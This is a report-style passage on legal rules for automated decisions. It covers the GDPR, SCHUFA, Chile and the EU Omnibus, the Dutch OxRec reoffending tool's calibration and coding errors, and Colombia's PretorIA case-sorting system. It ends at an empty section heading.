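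Dutch cases brought by drivers for ride-hailing companies show how much turns on this. The 2021 panel compared two rulings. In one, the court found that Uber staff always intervened before the company closed a driver's account for suspected fraud, so Article 22 did not apply. In the other, the court held that it did apply to Ola, which had withheld money from drivers as a penalty without any human part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the first ruling in 2023 and found that the human part in Uber's decisions was little more than symbolic. Two courts had thus looked at the same company's process and reached opposite conclusions about whether a person had decided anything. (How well reviewers check a tool's output is a question for later in the report.)

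### A score can be a decision

A second way around the rule is to split the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how such scores work, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender did not know how the score worked, so she could not get an explanation of the refusal from either organisation.

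In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape Article 22 because it decided nothing, and the lender could not provide information it did not have. A 2025 ruling addressed what the explanation must contain.

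The ruling also helps when a lender's clerk confirms the score, because it looks at how much the score influences the decision rather than whether someone confirmed it. But the Court gave no threshold for that influence. A score that decides 98% of cases probably falls under the ruling and one that decides 30% probably doesn't, but a lender in between could argue either way. An applicant also sees only their own refusal, while the test depends on how the lender treats all applicants.

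No court in Brazil, South Africa, China or South Korea appears to have adopted the "draws strongly" test. Brazil's Article 20 expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile, which arguably covers the credit agency without case law. South Korea's credit information law gives people a separate right to an explanation of automated credit assessments. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it. The 2025 Act's test of how far an organisation relied on profiling is somewhat similar, but the Act does not make the company that calculates a score responsible for the decision.

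### Chile drops "solely"

Chile's written law goes furthest. *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024) gives people a right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions "based on" automated processing that have legal effects or significantly affect them. The article omits the word "solely", so on its ordinary meaning it covers a loan officer who bases a refusal on a score, and possibly any official who uses one. Alessandri, a Chilean law firm, expects it to make lenders explain how they turn financial data into a credit score.

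Chile's safeguards also cover more cases than the GDPR's. When a European decision rests on a statute, Article 22 leaves suitable protection to that statute. Public agencies usually act under statutes, so the people they deal with may not be guaranteed a human reviewer. Chile requires an explanation, human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to request review in every case, including those the law exempts from the right against automated decisions.

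It is doubtful that the Chilean article's wider scope will last. Some Chilean legal writing already describes it as a ban on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, although the drafters did not copy that word from the European text. If regulators and judges follow that reading, the article will apply no more broadly than Article 22, despite its broader wording. This is the kind of change Legrand had in mind, except that here the foreign meaning may override the local wording.

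There is no practice yet to settle the question. Chile's law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and a new data-protection agency should have been running by 1 June. Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that the agency was not running and that associations of large companies were asking for a delay. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes a bill to postpone the law by a year without changing its main duties. Congress passed a version in November that sets the start at 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the government will appoint the agency's board early so that it can set criteria before then. Article 8 bis is not in force unless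 the government failed to enact the bill before the original date.

### Europe may change its own rule

The EU rule that other countries have copied may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The most important change concerns contracts. An organisation may currently automate a decision if that is "necessary" for a contract, and regulators have read this strictly, so a lender whose staff could reasonably do the job may fail the test. The proposal would allow automation even if a person could have taken the decision.

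The Commission argues that the change clarifies the rule. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the package's amendments as technical and intended to preserve the same standard of protection. The campaign group Liberties lists automated decisions among its concerns and points to the Dutch welfare scandal. The critics have the better argument on contracts, because a lender could replace a working human process with software without weakening its legal position. The word "solely" would stay, so it would still be unclear what the clerk must do.

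The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, worked through drafts such as Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that by June the Council seemed likely to accept less reform of the GDPR than the Commission wanted. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported that Parliament was still working out its position that month and expected an impact study in October. Article 22 keeps its present wording until both institutions agree on a new one. If they do, the rule that Brazil, South Africa and the others copied will no longer exist in that form, as happened when France changed its reading of the civil code.

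### How far the rule reaches into court

The right is weakest in the courts, although French legislators had worried about courts from the start. The GDPR covers civil and administrative courts, but data-protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant who suspects that a judge relied on software has to go through the courts. Criminal justice is covered by a 2016 directive on law enforcement instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 does not include the GDPR's right to contest the result.

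Elsewhere the exclusions are often wider. South Africa's Act does not apply to the judicial functions of the courts, and it exempts police and prosecution work to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. Brazil leaves public security and criminal investigation to a separate statute. China's law formally covers state bodies, including courts, though it is unclear whether anyone could use Article 24 to challenge a judgment. *El nuevo sistema de protección de los datos personales* (Riveros Ferrada, Aldunate Lizana and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on Chile's new law published by the judiciary's training academy, treats data-protection guarantees as relevant to procedure, evidence and the reasons judges give. Colombia's 2012 data-protection statute has no rule on automated decisions, so anyone affected by the software in the country's Constitutional Court has to rely on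 constitutional and procedural law.

Even where the law covers criminal courts, a sentence normally falls outside the rule because a judge is involved. France still has the stricter rule. Its data-protection law forbids courts to base a decision about a person's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. A French judge who cited a score like OxRec as a reason for a longer sentence would find that decision very hard to defend legally. If the judge did not mention the score, its influence would be much harder to detect.

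The Dutch defendant from the first section could try to argue, as in SCHUFA, that if probation officers and judges nearly always followed OxRec, the score was in substance the decision. But the Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR in a case about contracts, and a sentence depends on the offence and many other factors that don't affect a credit refusal. He would also need evidence of how strongly people drew on the score, and the Dutch government has told parliament that nobody can reconstruct that.

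## Does a risk score stay accurate abroad, and who notices if it does not?

The Dutch defendant who wants to prove that officials drew strongly on OxRec also faces the problem that the score was wrong. Probation officers in the Netherlands began using OxRec in April 2018, and their software calculated the score incorrectly until at least autumn 2025. Yet the formula had passed a large test on Dutch records before any officer used it.

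### How well OxRec ranks people

A risk score may be good at ranking people by how likely they are to reoffend but bad at estimating each person's percentage risk, or the reverse. AUC measures how good the ranking is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen released prisoner who commits a violent offence within two years had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not.

OxRec had an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending within two years when its developers tested it on Swedish prisoners whose records they had not used to build it. This means that, given one prisoner who reoffended violently and one who did not, it gave the first a higher risk score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the cut-off the developers chose, it flagged 67% of the people who went on to commit a violent offence and 30% of those who did not. Of the people it flagged, 63% did not reoffend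 violently, partly because violent reoffending was fairly uncommon.

The Dutch probation services asked the developers to test OxRec on Dutch data before they adopted it. The test used two years of follow-up data on 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, all assessed in 2011 or 2012. For violent reoffending among the released prisoners, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.70). OxRec therefore ranked 18 more pairs in every hundred correctly than guessing would, down from 26. For the other outcomes, and for the people on probation, the AUC was between about 0.65 and 0.69. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calls an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 reasonable and one between 0.6 and 0.7 limited.

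Some of the loss probably arose because eleven of the thirteen questions mean something different in the Dutch version. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's own children. For alcohol, the Swedish data contained diagnoses, while the Dutch records showed only that somebody drank a lot. The developers thought officers' answers might be more exact than the old records, so 0.68 could be a minimum.

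Risk assessment tools often lose accuracy when used outside the population they were developed on. In Belgian field studies, the HCR-20, a widely used checklist for assessing violence risk, had an AUC of 0.60 among forensic psychiatric patients. The PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, had an AUC of only 0.55 among released prisoners, barely better than guessing.

### Why the percentages go wrong

A risk tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people it gives a 20% chance of reoffending do reoffend. OxRec was at first poorly calibrated in the Netherlands. Dutch prisoners looked riskier than Swedish ones because they were younger (a median age of 30 against 36) and more of them had an earlier conviction for violence (67% against 53%). But they reoffended less. Within two years, 16% committed a violent offence, compared with 21% in Sweden, and 44% committed any offence, compared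 with 59%. The formula doesn't include how often the police solve crimes, how quickly courts convict or what help people get after release, and any of these could make the same man less likely to appear in the Dutch reoffending figures.

In an invented example, an agency adopts a tool from a country where 20% of released prisoners commit a violent offence within two years, while 10% do in the agency's own country. The tool gives a man a 30% chance of such an offence. The correction is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. His odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The average odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the tool's original country and 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 in the agency's, which is 0.444 times as high. Multiplying his odds by 0.444 gives 0.190, a probability of 0.190/1.190, or about 16%.

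In the Dutch bands for violent reoffending, 30% or more is "high" and 10% to 29% is "medium", so he moves from high to medium although nothing about him has changed. Everybody else's odds shrink by the same factor, so nobody overtakes anybody and the AUC stays exactly the same. An agency that checked only the AUC would conclude that the tool worked as well as ever, while its officers told judges that medium-risk people were high-risk. (The calculation assumes that each risk factor matters as much in one country as in the other and that only the overall level differs.)

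The developers corrected OxRec in a similar way. The tool adds up a person's weights to a total, T, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 − S^exp(T), where S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. For the Netherlands, they estimated new values of S and multiplied every total by the same number, k, so the formula became 1 − S^exp(k × T). People with higher totals still get higher probabilities, so this correction, called recalibration, cannot change how the tool ranks people. Afterwards, the predicted number of reoffenders matched the actual number.

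That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the developers checked the adjusted formula on the same people they had used to adjust it, and choosing S to fit a group almost guarantees that the group's total comes out right. They could also have re-estimated each weight on Dutch data, but they decided this was unnecessary once the totals agreed. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thinks the probation services should have had the weights re-estimated, either before 2018 or later with the data that officers had collected since. The changed definitions support the inspectorate's view, because changing what one question means affects the right weight for all the others.

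Evidence from England supports the developers. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770 people who left prison in 2017–18 and moved to the Thames Valley. The risk factors had much the same effects as in Sweden, and the AUC was 0.71. The predicted percentages were wrong again, this time far too low.

| | Sweden | Netherlands, released prisoners | England |
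|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, violent reoffending within two years | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| People who reoffended violently within two years | 21% | 16% | 43% |
| Error of the Swedish percentages | – | Too high | Too low |

The violent reoffending rate in the English study was about twice that in the Swedish one. The English study counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offence, while the Swedish one counted only convictions. Beaudry and colleagues think this explains most of the gap, since official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar. A percentage from a risk score therefore means little unless the reader knows what counts as reoffending. The researchers recalibrated the formula for England too, and cite a similar result from Tajikistan, a much poorer country. Developers of OxRec took part in both the Dutch and the English tests, so the favourable evidence is not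 fully independent.

The developers also moved the boundaries between low, medium and high. They chose the Dutch cut-offs so that each band would hold roughly the same share of people as in Sweden, rounded to the nearest 10%. A "high" score therefore partly reflects where somebody ranks among Dutch offenders. Of 1,000 released prisoners like those in the Dutch test, about 840 would commit no violent offence within two years, but the lower cut-off would still put about 570 of them (68%) in the "medium" or "high" band for violence, including about 50 in "high".

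### What the inspectors found in the software

In 2025 Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid compared the probation services' source code with the published formula, which apparently nobody had done before. The inspectorate found three errors, all dating from 2018 according to the version history.

The most serious error concerned the recalibration, which had produced separate Dutch versions of the formula for people who had been in prison and people who had not. The program applied each version to the wrong group, so it overstated the risk of people who had not been in prison and understated the risk of those who had. It also classed anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, but because the versions were swapped, these people happened to get the right one. The last error was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the general score, 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowers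 a drug user's estimated rate of reoffending by about 6%.

Repairing only the swap would give short-term prisoners the wrong version for the first time. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that the probation services had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other adjustments, but did not say whether they had also changed the six-month rule.

Careful adaptation made this fault possible, because a single Swedish formula for everybody would have left nothing to swap. The argument that borrowed rules work better when the receiving system adapts them therefore needs a qualification for software, since a programmer can get each local change wrong and somebody has to test it.

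Rechecking the AUC would probably have missed the swap too. Within each group, the wrong version still gives a higher probability to a person with a higher total, so the order stays the same. A calibration check would have been much more likely to catch it, at least for general reoffending, where the two versions differ most. It only requires comparing each group's average score with the share of its members who reoffend. The Dutch government has the reoffending figures because its research centre, the WODC, measures them every two years. 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026) contains the letter about the latest round, which covers 2012 to 2022 and separates people leaving prison from those finishing community service or probation supervision. OxRec's Dutch percentages are still based on people assessed in 2011 and 2012.

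Two other departures from the Swedish formula were deliberate. The original uses migration background, which would have been direct discrimination in the Netherlands. The Dutch version instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch records had no data on it. Recalibration offsets the effect of both choices on a group's average score, but they still affect individual scores. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis cannot enter this, so the client's score comes out too low.

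To measure the combined effect, the inspectors calculated the score twice for each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch program did.

| Result of the simulation | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
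| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

Some errors in the general score exceeded 15 points. People have often quoted these results loosely. A member of parliament asked about wrong estimates in "about a quarter" of cases, and the government replied with figures of 21% and 6%. But these percentages are shares of possible answer sheets, and each sheet counts once, however rare it is among real people. Severe mental illness is rare, for example, so the simulation probably contains too many people whose score was too low for that reason. Nobody has published the share of real reports with a wrong band, which could be higher or lower than 21%.

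The ministry also attributed the whole 21% to faults in the software. But the simulation combined the effects of those faults with the effects of the missing questions on migration and mental illness, so correcting the code will not bring the figure down to zero. Part of the remainder results from complying with Dutch law on discrimination.

The errors could have changed the label for the man in the first section, whose report gave him a 36% chance of any new offence within two years. If he had not been in prison and his score was too high by the average amount, the right figure was 29.8%, and the judge should have been shown "low" instead of "medium". The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and all of them cite the general score, which had the larger errors.

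### Neighbourhood and income

The inspectors' other main concern was discrimination. OxRec uses a person's income and a score for how deprived their neighbourhood is. The Dutch human rights institute regards both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, including showing that they make the tool substantially better and that there is no reasonable alternative. The probation services had not shown either.

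They had argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood score hardly matters, because it changes the result by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. This is a weak defence, since a question with so little effect is hard to justify keeping. The average also hides larger differences. Each step on the ten-step neighbourhood scale multiplies the estimated rate of violent reoffending by 1.03, so the rate in the most deprived tenth is about 1.3 times that in the least deprived. Under the Swedish weights, a man who scores 30% in the most deprived kind of neighbourhood would score about 24% in the least deprived, enough to move him from "high" to "medium" in the Dutch bands.

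The developers reply that human judgement may be more biased than a formula, and that the Dutch test showed no systematic overestimation of risk. Both points are reasonable, but the test results did not include calibration by ethnic group. Suppose a score gives everyone a 20% risk, and 21% of the majority reoffend but only 16% of a minority that makes up a fifth of those scored. The overall rate is 20%, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated even though it overstates the minority's risk.

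### Why the safeguards missed the fault

OxRec had more safeguards than most borrowed tools. They all failed to reveal the errors, for different reasons.

The validation came too early to catch errors in the probation services' program, because researchers tested the formula on old records with their own statistical software before the program was in use. It covered only convicted people, although officers also score suspects awaiting trial. A far smaller test, comparing the program's result for one invented person with the result worked out from the published formula, would have caught the swap. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the existing software tests were not good enough to detect the faults.

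The officers' training mostly taught them to trust the tool. A training podcast compared an officer's own judgement to tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it low should check whether the percentage is only a point or two from the next band, and adjust their judgement accordingly. That advice makes little sense for a score that was off by about five points on average. The program did not show officers the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. Experience did not help much either, because officers often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend.

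The probation services stressed human judgement more than any other safeguard. In 2023 and 2024 officers' final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same view without it. Five officers interviewed by the inspectors gave mixed accounts. Some said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could settle doubtful cases, while others said they still had to justify the assessment fully and could depart from the score. Even an alert officer would struggle to notice that the scores were inaccurate, because officers see one client at a time and a figure of 36% looks no more suspicious than 30%.

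The remaining 22% of cases, more than 9,500 a year, may have been the organisation's best clue. Nobody appears to have tabulated the officers' overrides. A simple table would have pointed to the swap if officers regularly rated people who had not been in prison as lower risk than OxRec did, and former prisoners as higher risk.

The defendant and the judge received the score as intended, but it was wrong and nothing showed the error. Because the formula was public, a lawyer with the thirteen answers and a statistician's help could in principle have recalculated the score, but this would have been expensive for a defendant who had no reason to suspect a fault. Publishing the formula also drew outside scrutiny to it, although the formula was correct and the error was in the program, which outsiders could not examine. In 2020, for example, the law professor Gijs van Dijck criticised the neighbourhood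 score, and members of parliament asked questions about it.

By July 2025, more than seven years after they began using OxRec, the probation services had still not entered it in the public Algorithm Register. The entry was last changed on 15 December 2025, after the inspectors had reported the faults to the services' managers. It lists the tool as in use, with "always meaningful human intervention", and does not mention the errors. It also states that the services had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the study of privacy risks that European law requires for profiling. The inspectors had found that no such assessment covered the risk tools, and in February 2026 the ministry wrote only that the services had ordered one for OxRec. People can learn that a tool exists from an entry written by the agency that uses it, but somebody has to check the entry's other claims.

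An inspectorate found the swapped formulas because it had the power to read the code and staff who could understand it. This was its first investigation of algorithms, and if it had started with another agency, the formulas might still be in use.

### The pause

The inspectors reported their first findings in July 2025, and the probation services stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in between, though for part of that period without the swap. When a member of parliament asked why the services had not stopped earlier, the state secretary answered that a pause affects the daily work of many officers and that new working arrangements took time to prepare (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, 2026). The inspectors had recommended a pause if quick repairs were impossible, but noted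 the services' warning that a pause would seriously disrupt their work.

During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending with the same structured questionnaire about a person's life, but without OxRec at the end, and a colleague may check the result. The government accepted all the recommendations. Before OxRec returns, the probation services must verify the whole program. They will also examine whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate, set up a protocol for regular evaluation, and justify each risk tool in writing.

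It may be possible to recalculate the scores even if, as the government maintains, nobody can reconstruct the officers' advice. None of the published replies proposes this, but officers entered thirteen answers for each person, and the inspectors thought the data collected since 2018 was good enough to retrain the formula. If they were right, the services could run the old answers through a corrected program and list everyone whose band was wrong. People still serving a sentence could then learn of the error and ask for a review.

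The replies also differ in how much influence they attribute to the advice. The letter to parliament stresses that every report is based on human judgement. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note that officials gave the state secretary a week earlier, states that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but none appears to have followed by early December, and OxRec does not seem to have returned to use.

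### Does a formula count as AI?

The EU's AI Act sets duties on accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Properly applied, these would have required the kind of testing that was missing for OxRec. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid says the probation services must meet most of these duties by 2 August 2030, since OxRec was already in use. The services have agreed only to examine whether the Act applies to OxRec.

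The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after it enters use, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so the probation services' argument that OxRec does not keep learning does not by itself exclude it from the definition. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* points out that most machine-learning systems also stay fixed once in use, so the argument would exclude most of what people call AI.

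It is harder to say what "infers" means, since even a pocket calculator derives output from input. The inspectors treated the way OxRec got its weights, from past cases with known outcomes, as supervised machine learning. One objection is that the European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many factors, so this exclusion does not fit it well. Another objection is that a person chose OxRec's factors and how to combine them, and the computer only estimated the weights, whereas a neural network finds the combinations itself. But some spam filters also only estimate weights within a structure that a person has chosen, and computer scientists classify them as machine learning.

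*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* finds no firm technical line between statistics and machine learning. Statisticians usually aim to explain and machine-learning specialists to predict. OxRec predicts, which supports the inspectors' position, but the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly. A narrow reading could exclude a score that affects people's liberty, in a field the Act expressly lists as high-risk, while a broad one could bring decades-old statistical methods in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act.

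The line the inspectors drew is hard to defend. They left the scoring rules of STATIC-99R and two related tools outside the Act as human inventions, but those rules also came from statistical research. The Act's exception for human-made rules seems meant for simpler things, such as a database filter. On the inspectors' reasoning, a developer might escape the Act by rounding a formula's weights to whole points and presenting them as a rule.

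### Ewert and the tools nobody tested

There is less Dutch evidence for the tools that the inspectors left outside the Act than for OxRec. Researchers tested STATIC-99R on Dutch men, using data from 1995 to 2002, and found an AUC of 0.74, but they did not examine its calibration. Officers also use STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times a year and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times, to assess changeable factors such as hostility or loneliness. Both tools come from North America, and the probation services have no record of any Dutch test. For all three tools, officers see a label without a percentage, and the same label can start at a different level of risk than it does on OxRec. "High" on STATIC-99R starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, but on OxRec it starts at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. Officers' final assessments matched these tools' ratings in 82% of cases, slightly more often than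 they matched OxRec's.

The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a similar gap in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess him, including the PCL-R and Static-99, the predecessor of STATIC-99R. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The tools had moved between populations within one country, from the mostly non-Indigenous people their developers had studied to a minority with a different history.

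The majority relied on an ordinary provision of the corrections statute, which requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. They held that test results count as such information. The service had breached its duty because it had known for years about the concern that the tools might be culturally biased and had kept using them without finding out whether they were. Two judges dissented, reading the provision as a rule about keeping good records.

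The Court did not find that the tools misjudged Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that they did, which is the most useful part of the judgment for people in his position, because a prisoner cannot run a validation study. The duty to check fell on the organisation that had the data. His constitutional claims failed, however, partly for lack of evidence about the tools' effects. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but it did not reverse any decision about him and came some eighteen years after he first complained.

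The Canadian duty would have applied to both OxRec and STATIC-99R, because it does not depend on whether a tool counts as AI. European data-protection law also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so a Dutch defendant could try a similar argument. A court would first have to accept, as the Canadian judges did, that a prediction can be inaccurate information about a person. The argument would be weaker against OxRec's formula, which was tested on Dutch offenders, than against STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The ministry saw no need to pause those two tools, so Dutch officers could keep using them while OxRec was being fixed.

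## What happens when a court rebuilds a foreign tool?

Dutch probation services kept the Swedish formula behind OxRec and adjusted it. Colombia's Constitutional Court started from an Argentine tool called Prometea, but dropped its main function and ended up with a different system, PretorIA. Research on borrowed law favours this kind of careful adaptation, though Colombia's general record gives little reason to expect it there.

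### 620,242 files and 404 rulings

A tutela is a request to a judge to protect a fundamental right, for example when a health insurer refuses treatment. Anyone can file one with any judge, who has ten days to decide, and the loser can appeal. Every file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a few cases to review and uses them to settle the law for everyone else. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), a study by the Colombian legal research group Dejusticia, reports that the court received 620,242 files in 2019 and issued 404 rulings on tutelas. This is about one ruling for every 1,500 files, although a single ruling sometimes settles several cases.

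Each month the Court draws two of its nine justices by lot to choose the cases. Law students on placement summarise the lower courts' rulings, and a unit with one member from each justice's office passes on those that look important, so the two justices do not read every file. A litigant can also ask them to consider a case. If they turn it down, another justice, the Attorney General, the Ombudsman or the state's legal defence agency can ask them within 15 days to reconsider. Otherwise the file goes back to the first court's archive.

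The statute lets the two justices choose cases "with no express grounds and at their sole discretion". In 2015, after allegations that a justice had taken bribes to influence the selection, the Court adopted a list of criteria, such as a new legal question, a lower court's disregard of precedent, or an urgent need to protect someone. The list guides the justices but doesn't give anyone a right to have a case chosen.

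### From the trial to the handover

Prosecutors in the city of Buenos Aires, who must give opinions on how certain cases before the city's highest court should end, have used Prometea since 2017. It compares a new file with earlier ones and proposes the same outcome, assuming the facts are alike. It can also draft the opinion, so a prosecutor who agrees only has to sign. University of Oxford's *Argentina* reports that Prometea predicts outcomes with 96% accuracy and that prosecutors approved all 33 of the rulings it suggested. The second figure is weak evidence, because it would be the same if prosecutors signed whatever they received. Prosecutors must review the output but do not have to disclose that they used the tool.

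Prometea reached Bogotá through a conference at the Universidad del Rosario in September 2018. Juan Corvalán, a Buenos Aires prosecutor who directs the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, heard there about the files piled up in the Court's corridors and asked to see them. The university offered to pay for his visit. That November the Court signed an agreement with both sides, and they tried Prometea on health cases until January 2019. The Court's recorded lessons were mostly difficulties, including poor data, legal language the software processed poorly, unsettled ownership of the code, and variables that might bias the results.

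The full Court then wanted to see other options before committing. It had no budget for the project, so it turned to an alliance that the Universidad del Rosario had set up with companies to support court reform. The alliance invited proposals from five teams, including MIT and New York University, and chose the Buenos Aires laboratory for its method, cost, timetable and knowledge of the Court. The competition was real but uneven, because the Argentines had already worked with the Court's files and the university that had brought them to Bogotá belonged to the alliance that picked them.

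On 8 July 2019, before development began, civil-society groups and academics held a workshop at the Court with assistant justices, computing staff and the official who coordinated the selection of cases. Dejusticia took part, so its study is not entirely an outsider's account. Saavedra and Upegui do not trace any feature of PretorIA to the workshop. The workshop's main value may have been that outsiders could ask questions before the Court had a finished system to defend.

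The alliance's backers included banks, an oil company and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce. Organisations like these can be parties to cases before the Court, so their money could have cast doubt on the tool. The backers paid the university, which managed the project. One agreement, worth 388 million pesos (about $115,000 at the time), also covered a workshop for judges. The backers had no say in the design, and the Court did not handle the money. This separation depended heavily on the university, which dealt with both the backers and the Court.

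Development ran from October 2019 to the end of June 2020, and the Court's staff defined what the system should look for. The Court then hired or assigned two computer scientists and two statisticians. Between July and October, the Argentine developers took them through the system in 15 sessions totaling about 26 hours, including several on the source code and on how to write its rules. The team reviewed the code, connected the system to the Court's other software and tested how often it classified rulings correctly. In the Netherlands, by contrast, probation officers used OxRec for seven years before anybody compared its code with the published formula.

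### What the Court left out

PretorIA labels the rulings that lower courts send in. Staff can search by label or word, see each ruling's labels, and produce statistics on the whole collection.

| | Prometea in Buenos Aires | PretorIA, as the Court designed it |
|---|---|---|
| When it enters a case | Before the court decides the outcome | Before the Court decides whether to look at the case |
| What it produces | A predicted outcome and a draft opinion | Labels, search results and statistics |
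| Where its answers come from | Similar past cases | Rules that the Court's staff wrote |
| How people use it | Typed or spoken conversation | A web page with search boxes |

The rules look for combinations of words. A hypothetical rule for the label "delayed treatment" might require a health insurer's name and the word "delay" or "postponed" in the same paragraph, and exclude rulings where the patient had already had the operation. When a ruling gets the wrong label, staff can find and rewrite the part of the rule responsible. Nobody could correct a prediction drawn from thousands of old files so directly. A label is also easier to check than a prediction, because a reader can open the document and see whether the label matches its contents.

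Readable rules still make mistakes. The invented rule would miss a case if the judge wrote that a patient "is still waiting for surgery". Sierra Cadena, the law professor who led the project, reports in *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia* (2024) that health accounted for 24.7% of the tutelas that reached the Court in 2022. At 5,000 files a day, that would be about 1,235 health cases, and a rule that missed one in twenty would miss about 60 of them daily. PretorIA also reads the lower court's ruling rather than the litigant's own words, so it can't find an important fact that the judge left out.

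The Court planned for such errors. Staff had labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand to compare with the software's labels, and the team said it would have to repeat this regularly for as long as it used the technique.

Accounts differ on whether PretorIA uses machine learning. Saavedra and Upegui found in late 2020 that it did not, while Sierra Cadena lists machine learning among its technologies. Ana María Ramos, an auxiliary magistrate at the Court, told a meeting in February 2024 that the sorting combines machine learning with other methods, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Tercera mesa multi-actor sobre regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024). The Court may have added machine learning after 2020, or people may be using the term loosely. If part of the sorting now comes from a trained model, staff can no longer explain every label by pointing to a rule.

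### How much explanation was there to lose?

The readable rules mainly help the Court's own staff, since litigants got very little explanation before PretorIA and still get very little. The two justices deliberate in secret, and nobody can appeal their choice. The published order gives brief criteria for the cases they select. One entry from August 2020 records only that the lower court had disregarded precedent and that the case challenged a judicial decision. The Court does not have to give individual reasons for the other 99.9% of files.

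Plaintiffs had no appeal against non-selection even before Prometea. GISWatch's *Enthusiasm and complexity* (2019), a civil-society study of the Prometea trial, overlooked this when it warned that plaintiffs might lose the chance to appeal because nobody can argue with a machine's decision. They did have the right to ask for consideration, and an official could ask the justices to reconsider. Both routes remain, and neither depends on the software's labels, so they can still bring the justices a case that the software missed, but they only help people who know about them and act in time.

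Saavedra and Upegui saw no tangible risk to individual rights. They argue that a litigant has already had a ruling and the chance of an appeal, and that nobody has a right to the Court's review. They are right about the law, but they understate the value of selection. The Court can overturn the ruling in a case it selects, and it sometimes extends the result to others in the same position. A woman whose insurer wrongly refused treatment loses a real chance to have the ruling overturned if the Court doesn't select her case, even though she had no legal right to that chance.

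PretorIA could have made the selection of cases more transparent. Sierra Cadena describes manual selection as opaque and driven more by chance and the media than by law. With labels on every ruling, the Court could publish how many cases of each kind arrived and how many it chose, which would let outsiders see what it neglects. It already holds public hearings about the selection and posts them on YouTube, so publishing these counts would be a modest step.

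### A finished system that did not exist

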